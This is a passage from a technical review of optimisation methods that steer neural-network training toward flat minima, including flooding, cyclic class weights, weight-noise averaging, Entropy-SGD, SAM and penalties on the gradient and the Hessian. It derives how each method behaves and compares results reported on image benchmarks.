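The noise is of order η¹⁰⁰, too small to matter in practice. It only keeps the weights from staying balanced in an unstable bounce, and Arora and colleagues did not need it in their experiments. The assumption of a smooth surface with zero loss is a more serious restriction, because cross-entropy never reaches zero. For logistic regression on separable data, the sharpness never exceeds the loss, so the curvature of √L across the gradient is at most √L/2. This curvature goes to zero instead of diverging, and the oscillation should die out. Weight decay can create a minimum at finite weights, but its loss is above zero. If that loss is 0.01 and g takes the square root of all of it, the slope factor at the minimum is 5 and the threshold at η = 0.1 is 4. Minima with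 a sharpness below 4 are then stable, and the drift can stop at one of them.

Except for LE with e₂ = 1 or more, the AP and LE functions also have a finite slope factor at zero loss, so they can cause a drift only while the sharpness is above the new threshold. The toy loss shows the difference. Each run in the table starts at x = 2 and y = 0.1, where the loss is 0.05.

| Training rule | Final x | Final sharpness | Highest loss on the way |
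|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss, η = 0.1 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 0.05 |
| LE(1, 0.6), η = 0.1 | 1.69 | 7.7 | 0.14 |
| Original loss, η = 0.25 | 1.27 | 5.2 | 0.92 |
| √L, η = 0.1 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 2 | 0.08 |

LE(1, 0.6) has a slope factor of 2.5 at zero loss, so with η = 0.1 its stability threshold is 8, the same as for the original loss with η = 0.25. Both runs end below this threshold, but the run on the original loss ends at a flatter minimum. It also swings much more widely and reaches a higher loss during training, because nothing shortens its steps as the loss rises.

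Arora and colleagues also tested whether their predictions hold at practical learning rates. They trained a VGG-16 network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent on √L, and separately with normalised gradient descent. To meet the theorem's conditions, they replaced ReLU with a smooth function, max-pooling with average pooling, and cross-entropy with squared error. The gradient lined up with the sharpest direction towards the end of training, the sharpness of L fell, and the product of the effective learning rate and the sharpness hovered around 2.

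In a second experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images until the loss was about 0.001. From there they continued with normalised gradient descent, and separately with a procedure that directly lowers the sharpness along the set of minima. The two runs matched closely in test accuracy, sharpness and weights. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but both experiments used small subsets of the data and no mini-batches.

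The proof applies only near the set of minima, while in Cohen and colleagues' experiments the sharpness stops rising much earlier in training. In later research described in the University of Oxford's *New study explains why neural networks prefer flatter solutions*, instabilities during training steer networks towards flatter regions, which fits the drift of the Polyak-type rule in *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima*. These results make it more plausible that large effective steps find flatter minima, but they concern unstable or adaptive steps on the original loss, not the AP and LE functions.

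With SGD, batch sharpness rather than full-batch sharpness settles at 2/η, so the edge-of-stability argument carries over only if the two respond to s in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained their ResNets with mini-batches, momentum, cross-entropy, weight decay and a falling learning rate, and neither the basin theorem nor the theorem on √L covers that combination.

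## Flooding and cyclic class weights

The AP and LE functions lengthen or shorten the gradient but never reverse it. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed a method called flooding that does reverse it. The network trains on

g(L) = |L − b| + b

where the flood level b is a small positive number that the user chooses. The slope factor is 1 above b and −1 below it, so the weights move downhill on the original loss until L drops below b, and then uphill. The "+ b" at the end has no effect on the gradient. In PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, flooding takes one extra line, and the program then differentiates `flood` instead of `loss`:

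`flood = (loss - b).abs() + b`

A network can classify every training image correctly while its loss is still above zero, and further training then mostly raises its confidence. Ishida and colleagues suspected that this further training is harmful. They expected the weights of a network held at a small, constant loss to drift into a flat region of the loss surface.

### What flooding does to the minima

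Flooding breaks two of the formal conditions for a vertical deformation. The slope factor is negative below b, and g has a kink at L = b, the value that training drives the loss towards. Local minima with a loss above b are unchanged, those with a loss below b become maxima, and every point where L equals b becomes a global minimum of the deformed loss. For L = ½x² + 10y² and b = 0.05, the minimum at the origin becomes a maximum surrounded by an ellipse of global minima. The gradient of L is not zero on this ellipse, so the weights keep stepping across it instead of settling there.

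These steps do not carry the weights far. With full-batch steps and no momentum, descent always lowers the loss on a parabola whose curvature a is below the stability threshold 2/η. An ascent step on this parabola starts at a loss below b and multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 + ηa, which is less than 3, so the loss afterwards is below 9b. With b = 0.05, the weights can leave such a basin only if the loss at its rim is below 0.45.

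With mini-batches, the program compares each batch's own loss L_m with b. Because the absolute value is a convex function, Ishida and colleagues could show that, for M batches of equal size,

|L − b| + b ≤ (1/M) Σ (|L_m − b| + b)

Mini-batch training minimises an upper bound on the flooded full-batch loss. Suppose b is 0.05 and two batches have losses of 0.02 and 0.08. Their average is exactly b, so flooding the average gives 0.05, while flooding each batch loss and then averaging gives 0.08. Training steps uphill on the first batch and downhill on the second, and this continues until every batch has a loss of exactly b.

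### An ascent step followed by a descent step

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, found a pattern in these steps. Suppose the loss at w₀ is just below b, and one ascent step lifts it above b. The next step is a descent:

w₁ = w₀ + η∇L(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − η∇L(w₁)

Adding the two gives

w₂ = w₀ − η [∇L(w₀ + η∇L(w₀)) − ∇L(w₀)]

The bracket is the change in the gradient over a short move of η∇L(w₀), which is approximately ηH∇L(w₀), where H is the Hessian. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so

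w₂ ≈ w₀ − (η²/2) ∇‖∇L‖²

When an ascent step and a descent step follow each other, in either order, their first-order effects cancel, leaving to leading order a small net step toward regions where the gradient is smaller. Karakida and colleagues point out that this equals one descent step on the penalty (η/2)‖∇L‖², so the learning rate η also sets the strength of the penalty. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes this net step a hundred times smaller.

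Whether smaller gradients mean a flatter minimum depends on the loss surface. In the toy valley L = (1 + x²)y², where the flattest minimum is at x = 0, small alternating descent and ascent steps move x towards zero. With learning rate η = 0.01 and flood level b = 0.05, x halves about every 69,000 steps, compared with about 13,900 for gradient descent on √L. Flooding's drift is proportional to b, so lowering b to 0.01 would make it five times slower.

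In the bowl L = ½x² + 10y², the same drift does not lead to a flatter minimum. At a loss of 0.05, the gradient has length 1.41 on the steep side of the bowl and 0.32 on the gentle side. Flooding moves the weights around this contour from the steep side to the gentle one. The gradient shrinks by a factor of 4.5, but the weights stay in the same basin, which has a sharpness of 20.

Karakida and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of b = 0.05. The gradient norm began to fall around the tenth epoch, when the loss neared the flood level, and runs with a higher initial learning rate ended with a smaller norm, as the theory predicts. These results support the link between flooding and a steepness penalty, but they are not evidence of a flatter basin, for the reason the bowl example shows.

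The derivation also assumes full-batch gradients. With mini-batches, the ascent and descent steps use different images, which leaves a term η(g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the two batch gradients. This term is first order in η and the penalty is second order, so at small learning rates this difference between batches can easily outweigh the penalty.

### The original experiments

Ishida and colleagues began with three artificial two-class problems with 100 training points each, and flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels. They then used five image datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The image networks trained for 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum of 0.9. For each setting, they tried flood levels from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out training images. They also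 tested early stopping, which selects the network from the epoch with the best held-out accuracy.

| Data and network | Plain | Early stopping | Flooding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians, 10% flipped labels | 78.44% | 81.09% | 83.59% | 83.87% |
| Spiral, 10% flipped labels | 82.38% | 84.48% | 87.64% | 88.01% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, batch normalisation | 92.98% | 92.81% | 93.80% | 93.74% |
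| SVHN, ResNet-18, weight decay | 93.20% | 92.99% | b = 0 chosen | 93.42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 75.38% | 74.98% | 75.31% | 75.52% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44, augmentation and learning-rate cuts | 88.05% | 88.06% | 89.61% | 89.48% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | 46.00% | 46.87% | 45.83% | 46.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44, augmentation and learning-rate cuts | 63.38% | 63.24% | 63.70% | b = 0 chosen |

The gains are large where the labels are noisy and mostly small on clean images. The best CIFAR-10 result is 1.5 points above plain training, well outside the sampling error of about 0.3 points for 10,000 test images. The 0.3-point gain on CIFAR-100 is about as large as that error. The paper gives standard deviations over ten runs for the artificial problems but not for the image datasets.

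Flooding changed the test loss more than the accuracy. In most settings the test loss fell, rose and then fell again, ending lower than without flooding. The networks usually still classified every training image correctly at the chosen flood level.

To check flatness, Ishida and colleagues plotted the loss along a line through the weights when a batch's loss first fell below b and again at the end of training. The test loss was lower and flatter at the end. This is weak evidence for a flatter basin, since lower confidence alone can flatten a network's loss curve. Shrinking all the output scores reduces the loss on misclassified images, and its slope, without changing any prediction. The paper gives no Hessian eigenvalues, but it reports that flooded networks tended to have larger training-loss gradients than ordinary ones, as one would expect of weights on the wall of a basin.

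They also prove that the flooded training loss estimates the expected loss on new data with lower mean squared error than the ordinary training loss does, if b lies below that expected loss and the training loss sometimes falls below b. The proof applies to a function chosen before seeing the data, not to a network trained on that data, so it cannot explain why training with flooding would find a better network.

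### Variants and reruns

Networks with the same average loss of 0.05 can be very different. In one, every image might have a loss of 0.05, while in another, 99% of images might have a loss near zero and the rest a loss of 5. *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 paper on iFlood, a variant of flooding, found that flooding could produce solutions that differ in generalisation and in their predictions for individual images. iFlood applies the flooding formula to each image's loss before averaging, so it is not a vertical deformation.

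AdaFlood gives each image its own flood level. An auxiliary network that has not trained on the image assigns a probability p to its correct class, and the level is −ln((1 − γ)p + γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, limits the effect of the auxiliary network's errors. An image with p = 0.01 gets a level of 0.68 at γ = 0.5, compared with 4.61 at γ = 0. The loss can then fall to zero on easy images while staying high on mislabelled ones. Bae and colleagues report that AdaFlood generally beats flooding and iFlood and is more robust to noise. It usually requires training five auxiliary networks, but for models as large as ResNet-18 there is a scheme that needs less compute and fine-tunes copies of one network.

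Cai, Peng and Du (2021), in *Jitter*, avoid the search for b by drawing a new flood level at random for every batch. Their standard version draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They calculate an effective flood level of 0.40 and report larger gains than from flooding. The effective level is misleading, because the average step goes downhill at every loss above zero. At a batch loss L, the average slope factor over the draws is 2Φ(L) − 1, where Φ(L) is the probability that a draw falls below L. This factor is 0.08 at a loss of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 2.30. Jitter therefore behaves like a deformation that flattens low losses, with a random sign added to each step.

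*Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (Holland and Nakatani, 2023) is the most useful independent test of flooding. It reruns flooding and compares it with plain training, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes a second gradient at each step to find flatter regions, and a new method, SoftAD. SoftAD multiplies each image's gradient by (ℓ − b)/√((ℓ − b)² + 1), where ℓ is the image's loss and b is the flood level. This factor changes sign smoothly at b, so images with losses near b have little influence. The smoothness also allows a convergence guarantee for SoftAD's objective itself, whereas the paper's guarantee for flooding covers only a smoothed upper bound.

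They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 on SVHN, and a small network on FashionMNIST (images of clothing). Each run lasted 500 epochs, without weight decay or learning-rate cuts. The table shows the test loss minus the training loss at the end of training.

| Data | Plain | Flooding | SAM | SoftAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.60 | 3.11 | 3.67 | 2.70 |
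| FashionMNIST | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| SVHN | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Flooding cut the gap by more than half on the CIFAR datasets, but all four methods had comparable test accuracy, with SAM slightly ahead. So the loss improved greatly mainly because the models were less confident when they were wrong. On CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, tuning on the validation images gave b = 0.01, the lowest value tried, in every trial.

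Newer work has continued to move away from a single threshold for the whole batch. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) applies flooding separately to each class, for datasets in which some classes have far more images than others.

### Class weights that rise and fall

Ruiz-García, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Tilting the playing field*, change the loss surface over time instead of by height. Their dynamical loss function multiplies the cross-entropy ℓⱼ of each image j by a weight for its class yⱼ:

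F(t) = Σ Γ_yⱼ(t) ℓⱼ

The raw weight of one class at a time rises linearly from 1 to A over T/2 steps and returns to 1 over the next T/2, while the other raw weights stay at 1. The program rescales all C weights to sum to C. After T steps, it moves on to the next class, so a full cycle takes CT steps. The amplitude A sets how strongly the loss emphasises a class, and the period T sets for how long. With ten classes and A = 50, the emphasised class peaks at a weight of 8.5 while the others drop to 0.17.

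Two networks with the same original loss can have different values of F, so this is not a vertical deformation. Since the weights are always positive, any network with zero loss on every image is a global minimum of F throughout the cycle. Other minima move. For example, if two classes have the losses ½(x + 1)² and ½(x − 1)², the minimum is at x = 0 with equal weights, at −0.8 with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and at 0.8 half a cycle later, when the weights have swapped. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so strictly speaking, the minima of a real classifier move too.

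Cyclic class weights also change the curvature of the loss. Suppose the two classes have curvatures of 5 and 30 in some valley, and the stability threshold is 20. The curvature of the average weighted loss is 7.5 when the loss emphasises the first class, 17.5 when the class weights are equal, and 27.5 when it emphasises the second. Plain gradient descent could settle in this valley, because 17.5 is below the threshold. With cyclic weights, the valley narrows until the curvature exceeds the threshold and the steps overshoot. The parameters then bounce between the valley's walls and may land in another valley.

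Ruiz-García and colleagues observed this sequence in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained with full-batch gradient descent on 300 points arranged in a three-armed spiral, with A = 70 and T = 5,000. The valley widened and sank in the first half of each period, then narrowed and rose in the second. Once the largest Hessian eigenvalue crossed a threshold, the loss began to alternate between two values, and it split again as more eigenvalues crossed. After ten periods, the network had reached a valley wide enough that the eigenvalues stayed below the threshold from then on. *Dynamical loss functions shape landscape topography and improve learning* (Lavin and Ruiz-García, 2024) later confirmed, across several amplitudes, periods and learning rates, that the threshold matches 2/η, the value known from the edge of stability.

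The accuracy gains depend heavily on the network:

| Network and data | Static loss | Cyclic weights | Settings that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 100 units, spiral | about 65% | about 90% | A from 5 to 20, T up to 300 |
| Myrtle5, a small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | about 73% | about 79% | A from 25 to 70, T up to 250 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 95.5% | No significant gain | None |

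The first two rows give validation accuracy, and the third gives test accuracy. The Myrtle5 figures are averages over 30 runs per setting, and accuracy improved across a broad range of settings, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Myrtle5 trained for 700 epochs without augmentation, and stopping the cycles after epoch 600 raised its accuracy further.

For the Wide ResNet, Ruiz-García and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may interfere, that the network may already train well enough, or that it trained for too few steps. The last explanation is plausible because its 200 epochs with batches of 1,024 cover only about five full cycles at T = 200, compared with almost 60 for Myrtle5 at T = 100.

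Lavin and Ruiz-García extended the method to mean squared error and again found the largest gains in small networks on the spiral data. One of their two versions multiplies the target output, instead of the error, by the class weight. This version moves even the zero-loss minima, because when the weight is 2.9, a network has to output 2.9 instead of 1 to reach zero loss. The original minima return only when all the weights are back at 1.

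### Flatness or a loss above zero

The flood levels in the noisy experiments suggest that flooding works largely by setting a sensible target for the loss. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, even a perfect classifier has an average cross-entropy of 0.33, because it cannot know which labels are wrong. For 5% the figure is 0.20, and for 1% it is 0.06. The levels that Ishida and colleagues' validation data selected rise in step:

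| Flipped labels | Lowest possible expected loss | Chosen b, spiral | Chosen b, sinusoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

A network whose training loss falls below the lowest possible expected loss has started to memorise wrong labels. Bae and colleagues justify AdaFlood in the same way, without appealing to flatness. They prove that, with perfect flood levels, the ideal classifier minimises the AdaFlood loss, whereas a network with zero training loss has an AdaFlood loss twice as large.

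Early stopping also keeps the loss above zero, but flooding beat it by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. The drift towards gentler slopes or the longer training may therefore also contribute. Training on max(L, b) would help separate these two explanations, because it also keeps the loss from falling far below b but has no ascent steps. Neither Ishida and colleagues nor Holland and Nakatani ran that comparison.

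A floor under the loss cannot explain the gains from cyclic weights, because Myrtle5 was trained for its last 100 epochs on the ordinary cross-entropy, which could fall towards zero. Bouncing out of narrow valleys is a better explanation, and it does occur in the spiral experiments. But the static runs in the CIFAR-10 comparison used the same learning rates as the cyclic runs, so a higher learning rate alone might have produced some of the gain. The paper also does not report the final sharpness of the Myrtle5 networks.

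Neither method noticeably slows a training step, since each needs only one gradient. The extra compute goes into the hyperparameter search. Ishida and colleagues' grid takes eleven training runs per setting, and *Flooding Regularization for Stable Training of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) notes that nobody has established a suitable range for b in supervised learning. Cyclic weights need an amplitude A, a period T and a stopping point. Trying five values each for A and T would take 25 runs, and the best amplitudes for Myrtle5 lie outside the range that worked for the narrow spiral network.

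## Losses that use the surrounding weights or penalise steepness

Any function g of the loss takes the same value wherever the loss is the same. In the toy valley L = (1 + x²)y², g(L) is therefore constant along the zero-loss floor, even though the minimum at x = 0 is the flattest. Gradient descent on g(L) can drift toward x = 0, but only while its steps keep bouncing between the valley walls.

Other methods change the objective so that, among weights with minimal training loss, flatter ones have a lower value. Training on such an objective requires the loss or gradient at weights near the current ones, or second derivatives, so most of these methods compute extra gradients.

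### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Add an independent random number ε with mean zero and variance v to every weight. For small noise, the loss becomes

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w) + ½ εᵀHε

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because ε averages to zero. In the last term, the product of two entries of ε averages to v if they belong to the same weight and to zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of the Hessian H remains:

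average of L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + (v/2) tr H

The trace tr H is the sum of H's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. On the floor of the toy valley the trace is 2(1 + x²), so the averaged loss is about v(1 + x²), which is lowest at x = 0. With v = 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.1, x halves about every 1,390 steps on average. This is ten times slower than gradient descent on √L, but it does not depend on instability.

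Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, prove that this drift occurs when the learning rate η and the noise in the weights are both small. The weights first fall to the set of points with zero loss, then slide along it towards a smaller trace over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηv). They also prove that, at small learning rates, the kind of mini-batch noise they analyse causes no drift over this many steps, or over 1/η times as many.

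Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, minimise the averaged loss directly. Their algorithm, LPF-SGD, splits each mini-batch into M parts and computes a gradient for each part with different noise added to the weights. It then updates the original weights using the average of these gradients. Filters with larger weights get more noise, and the noise grows during training.

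Each image still goes forward and backward through the network only once, so the amount of arithmetic is the same as for one ordinary gradient. The extra time comes mainly from working on smaller batches. On WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, a step took 0.292 seconds with SGD, 0.319 with M = 2 and 0.500 with M = 8. In 2022, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with basic augmentation had an error of 30.24% with momentum SGD and 29.45% with LPF-SGD.

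An older method weights the nearby points by how low their loss is. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, maximise a quantity they call local entropy:

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

Points w′ with a low loss contribute most to the integral, and γ sets how far from w they can lie. For a single weight with L = L₀ + ax²/2, the integral has an exact solution:

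−F = L₀ + ½ (aγ/(a + γ)) x² + ½ ln(a + γ) + constant

The curvature falls from a to aγ/(a + γ), which is always below γ, and the minimum rises by ½ ln(a + γ), which is larger for sharper minima. With γ = 100, a minimum of curvature 1 ends up below one of curvature 15 unless the flatter one's original loss is more than 0.065 higher. With γ = 1 this threshold is 1.04, so a small γ can favour a flat minimum that fits the training data much worse. When γ is large, the rise is close to a constant plus a/(2γ), the penalty that weight noise of variance 1/γ would add.

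For a real network, nobody can compute the integral, so Entropy-SGD estimates its gradient with an inner loop:

1. Copy the weights w to w′.
2. Take k noisy gradient steps on w′, each with a new mini-batch and a pull back towards w, and keep a running average μ of the positions.
3. Move the original weights towards that average: w ← w − η(w − μ).

Each Entropy-SGD update requires k gradients, and Chaudhari and colleagues used k between 5 and 20. In 2016 they trained All-CNN-BN, a plain convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The error was about the same with Entropy-SGD (7.81%) as with SGD (7.71%). The total number of gradients was also similar, because Entropy-SGD made far fewer updates. Bisla and colleagues later ran Entropy-SGD on WRN-28-10 and CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, and its error was 19.8%, against 19.1% for SGD and 17.4% for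 LPF-SGD.

Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that Entropy-SGD generalises better than SGD, but the proof assumes that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is close to zero. In the small digit classifier they measured, about 94% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

### The worst case within a small radius

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the average by a maximum. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, minimise

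max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

together with ordinary weight decay. At a minimum w*, the worst direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the worst-case loss is about L(w*) + ½ρ² × sharpness. The table compares three minima, treating all other directions as perfectly flat.

| Minimum | Original loss | Average loss, v = 0.0025 | Worst-case loss, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
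| One direction of curvature 15 | 0 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| One direction of curvature 1 | 0.01 | 0.0113 | 0.0113 |
| 100 directions of curvature 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0013 |

The original loss and every strictly increasing function of it are lower at the minimum of curvature 15 than at the single-direction minimum of curvature 1. Both neighbourhood losses reverse that order. They differ on the last row because the averaged loss depends on the sum of the curvatures in all 100 directions, while the worst-case loss depends only on the steepest one.

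Zheng, Zhang and Mao independently found the same objective in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*. They model each minimum as an upside-down Gaussian pit and calculate when the flatter of two pits has the lower worst-case loss. If the radius equals the sharp pit's narrowest width, a pit 10% shallower has the lower worst-case loss when the square of its narrowest width is at least 1.27 times the sharp pit's. A pit 30% shallower needs a factor of 3.5. With a larger radius, a pit that is hardly flatter can have the lower worst-case loss despite a much higher loss at its bottom, and the network then underfits.

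Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the mini-batch loss at w, and set ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient of the same mini-batch at w + ε.
3. Go back to w and apply the second gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

The second gradient depends on the first, so the program cannot compute them in parallel, and each update takes two forward and two backward passes. Foret and colleagues left out a term with second derivatives. In their first experiment with that term, accuracy fell, and they could not explain why.

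On the parabola L = ax²/2, SAM's update is x ← (1 − ηa)x − ηaρ sign(x). If a is below the stability threshold 2/η, the weight eventually bounces between plus and minus ηaρ/(2 − ηa). With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the loss stays at about 0.17 for a curvature of 15 and at 0.0000035 for a curvature of 1, while plain gradient descent would bring it to zero in both cases. SAM therefore keeps the weights off the bottom of sharp basins where gradient descent would settle, although the bounce shrinks when the schedule cuts the learning rate.

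### SAM's results at equal compute

Since a SAM step costs two gradients, a fair comparison gives SGD twice as many epochs. On CIFAR-100, Foret and colleagues let SGD train for either the standard or the doubled number and kept the better result. WRN-28-10 with basic augmentation then had an error of 16.5% with SAM and 18.8% with SGD. For ImageNet, their runs at three lengths allow a comparison at two budgets:

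| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | SGD, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | SGD, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

The figures are top-1 error. At the smaller budget, SAM was slightly worse than SGD on ResNet-50 and better on the two deeper networks. At the larger budget, it was better on all three, partly because the deeper networks overfitted with SGD at 400 epochs. SAM's error at 200 epochs was 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than that of the best SGD run of any length. These strong results from 2021 suggest that SAM helps most when a network is large enough, or trains long enough, to overfit.

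*Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026) reports that SAM reached 83.04% test accuracy with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs, and 82.49% after 100. In the same experiments, SAM's loss became invalid after about 30 epochs with 16-bit arithmetic, which speeds up training. Without 16-bit arithmetic, SAM took about four times as long as SGD for the same number of steps, and about twice as long when SAM ran for half as many epochs.

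### Why the uphill step needs its own mini-batch

The worst-case picture suggests that an uphill step computed from the full training set should work best, but that version improves accuracy little or not at all. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, explain why for a simpler version of SAM that does not rescale the uphill step to a fixed length. On average, it follows the gradient of

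L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/(2m)) tr V

m is the number of images that share one uphill step, and V is the covariance of the gradients of single images. The last term disappears when the full training set shares one step. Near a minimum of the cross-entropy, V is roughly equal to the Hessian, so the term penalises the Hessian's trace, like weight noise of variance ρ/m. Practical SAM may have more in common with averaging than its worst-case objective would imply. Smaller groups strengthen the penalty but take longer on a single processor, which has to handle them one after another.

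The uphill direction also matters. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026), SAM runs kept a high validation accuracy late in training. When a random direction replaced the uphill one, none of three runs reached 80% validation accuracy in the last 50 of 250 epochs, although they still fitted the training data well.

This result seems to conflict with LPF-SGD, which uses only random directions, but the length of the steps could explain the difference. Suppose a network has 11.7 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, and its Hessian has a trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 20. A step of length 0.05, the usual length in SAM, raises the loss by 0.025 along the sharpest direction but by only about 0.0000001 in a random direction, because almost all directions are nearly flat. Random noise would need a total length of about 24 to raise the loss by 0.025.

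### Penalties on the gradient

A program can add a penalty on the steepness at the current weights instead of evaluating the loss at other weights. In *CGD*, Saxena, Bodas and Yardi (2025) minimise L + λ‖∇L‖². For L = ax²/2, the squared gradient is 2aL, so at a loss of 0.1 with λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for a curvature of 5 and 0.2 for a curvature of 20. The point with higher curvature therefore has a higher penalised loss, even though the original losses are equal. At an exact minimum, the penalty is zero regardless of sharpness because the gradient is zero.

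The penalty still makes sharp minima harder to settle in, because it raises the parabola's curvature from a to a(1 + 2λa). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, gradient descent is stable only if a is below 10, compared with 20 without the penalty. A deformation with a constant slope factor of 2 gives the same threshold but doubles the curvature of every parabola, whereas the penalty raises a curvature of 1 by only 10%.

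The gradient of the penalty is 2λH∇L. Saxena and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian by using the approximation that also links flooding to the gradient norm, in which the gradient changes by about rH∇L(w) over a short move of r∇L(w). This takes two gradient computations per step, as in SAM. The update direction is (1 − ν)∇L(w) + ν∇L(w + r∇L(w)), where ν = 2λ/r. At ν = 1, only the gradient at the uphill point w + r∇L(w) remains, and the rule is SAM without the rescaling.

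The penalty keeps every minimum of L but can create false ones. Saxena and colleagues prove that the new points where descent can stop are those where the gradient of L is an eigenvector of its Hessian with eigenvalue −1/(2λ). Some maxima of L can also become minima. To avoid these problems, they follow the penalised direction only when it also goes downhill on L, and otherwise take an ordinary step.

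They tested the method on artificial functions, not image classifiers. On a quadratic with ten variables, the first step removed 97.91% of the loss, compared with 18.89% for gradient descent. Both used a learning rate of 0.01, so much of this lead comes from longer steps, which gradient descent could also have taken with a higher rate.

The closest evidence for gradient penalties in convolutional networks comes from SAM. Deng and Pang (2025) point out in *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* that SAM's second gradient, when expanded, is approximately the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖. SAM's accuracy gains are therefore indirect evidence for gradient penalties, as long as ρ is small.

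### Penalties on the Hessian

A penalty can also target sharpness directly. *Non-Convex Optimization with Spectral Radius Regularization* (Sandler, Klabjan and Luo, 2021) minimises L + μ max(0, R − K), where R is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian and K is the threshold above which the penalty applies. The penalty remains positive at a sharp minimum, where R exceeds K.

The Hessian of a large network is impossible to store, so the method finds its largest eigenvalue by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian to turn it towards the corresponding eigenvector. An extension of backpropagation computes these products exactly. With finite differences, each product would take one extra gradient and the derivative of the eigenvalue two more, so a step with k iterations would take about k + 3 gradients.

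In 2021, Sandler and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the USPS dataset of handwritten digits, with and without a penalty. All the models scored between 94.47% and 95.91% on the ordinary test set. The penalty had a larger effect in a non-convolutional network that predicted tree species from map data. The unpenalised network was more accurate on the original test data, but it lost accuracy as the researchers shifted the inputs, while the penalised networks did not.

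A formula can replace the power iteration in very small networks. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, penalise an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, calculated from the mean and spread of all the eigenvalues. They reached minima about as flat as SAM's, but the formula applies only to networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The bound can also be loose. With 1,000 weights, it is exact when one eigenvalue is 20 and the rest are zero, but when 100 eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are zero, it gives 9.6 for a true maximum of 1.

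### Cheaper versions of SAM

Most attempts to make SAM cheaper compute the second gradient less often or on less data:

- SS-SAM decides at random, for each step, whether to use SAM. With a probability of one half, it averages 1.5 gradients per step.
- AE-SAM uses SAM mainly in regions that seem sharp.
- LookSAM computes the second gradient every fifth step and reuses part of it in between, which averages 1.2 gradients.
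- ESAM perturbs only some of the weights and uses only the images that affect sharpness most.

Deng and Pang's method, ARSAM, stores the difference between SAM's two gradients and adds it to the ordinary gradient in later steps. ARSAM recomputes this difference more often when the difference grows relative to the ordinary gradient. They report accuracy comparable to SAM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at about 40% higher speed. By their formula, ARSAM runs 2/(1 + p) times as fast as SAM, where p is the share of steps that compute a second gradient, so 40% higher speed corresponds to a p of about 0.43. *ZO-SAM* (2026) replaces one of SAM's two backward passes with a gradient estimated from loss values.

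Some new variants of SAM aim to save compute, but *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) instead searches once per epoch for a better uphill direction. The search uses 20 to 40 extra forward passes and adds at most about 2.5% to SAM's compute.

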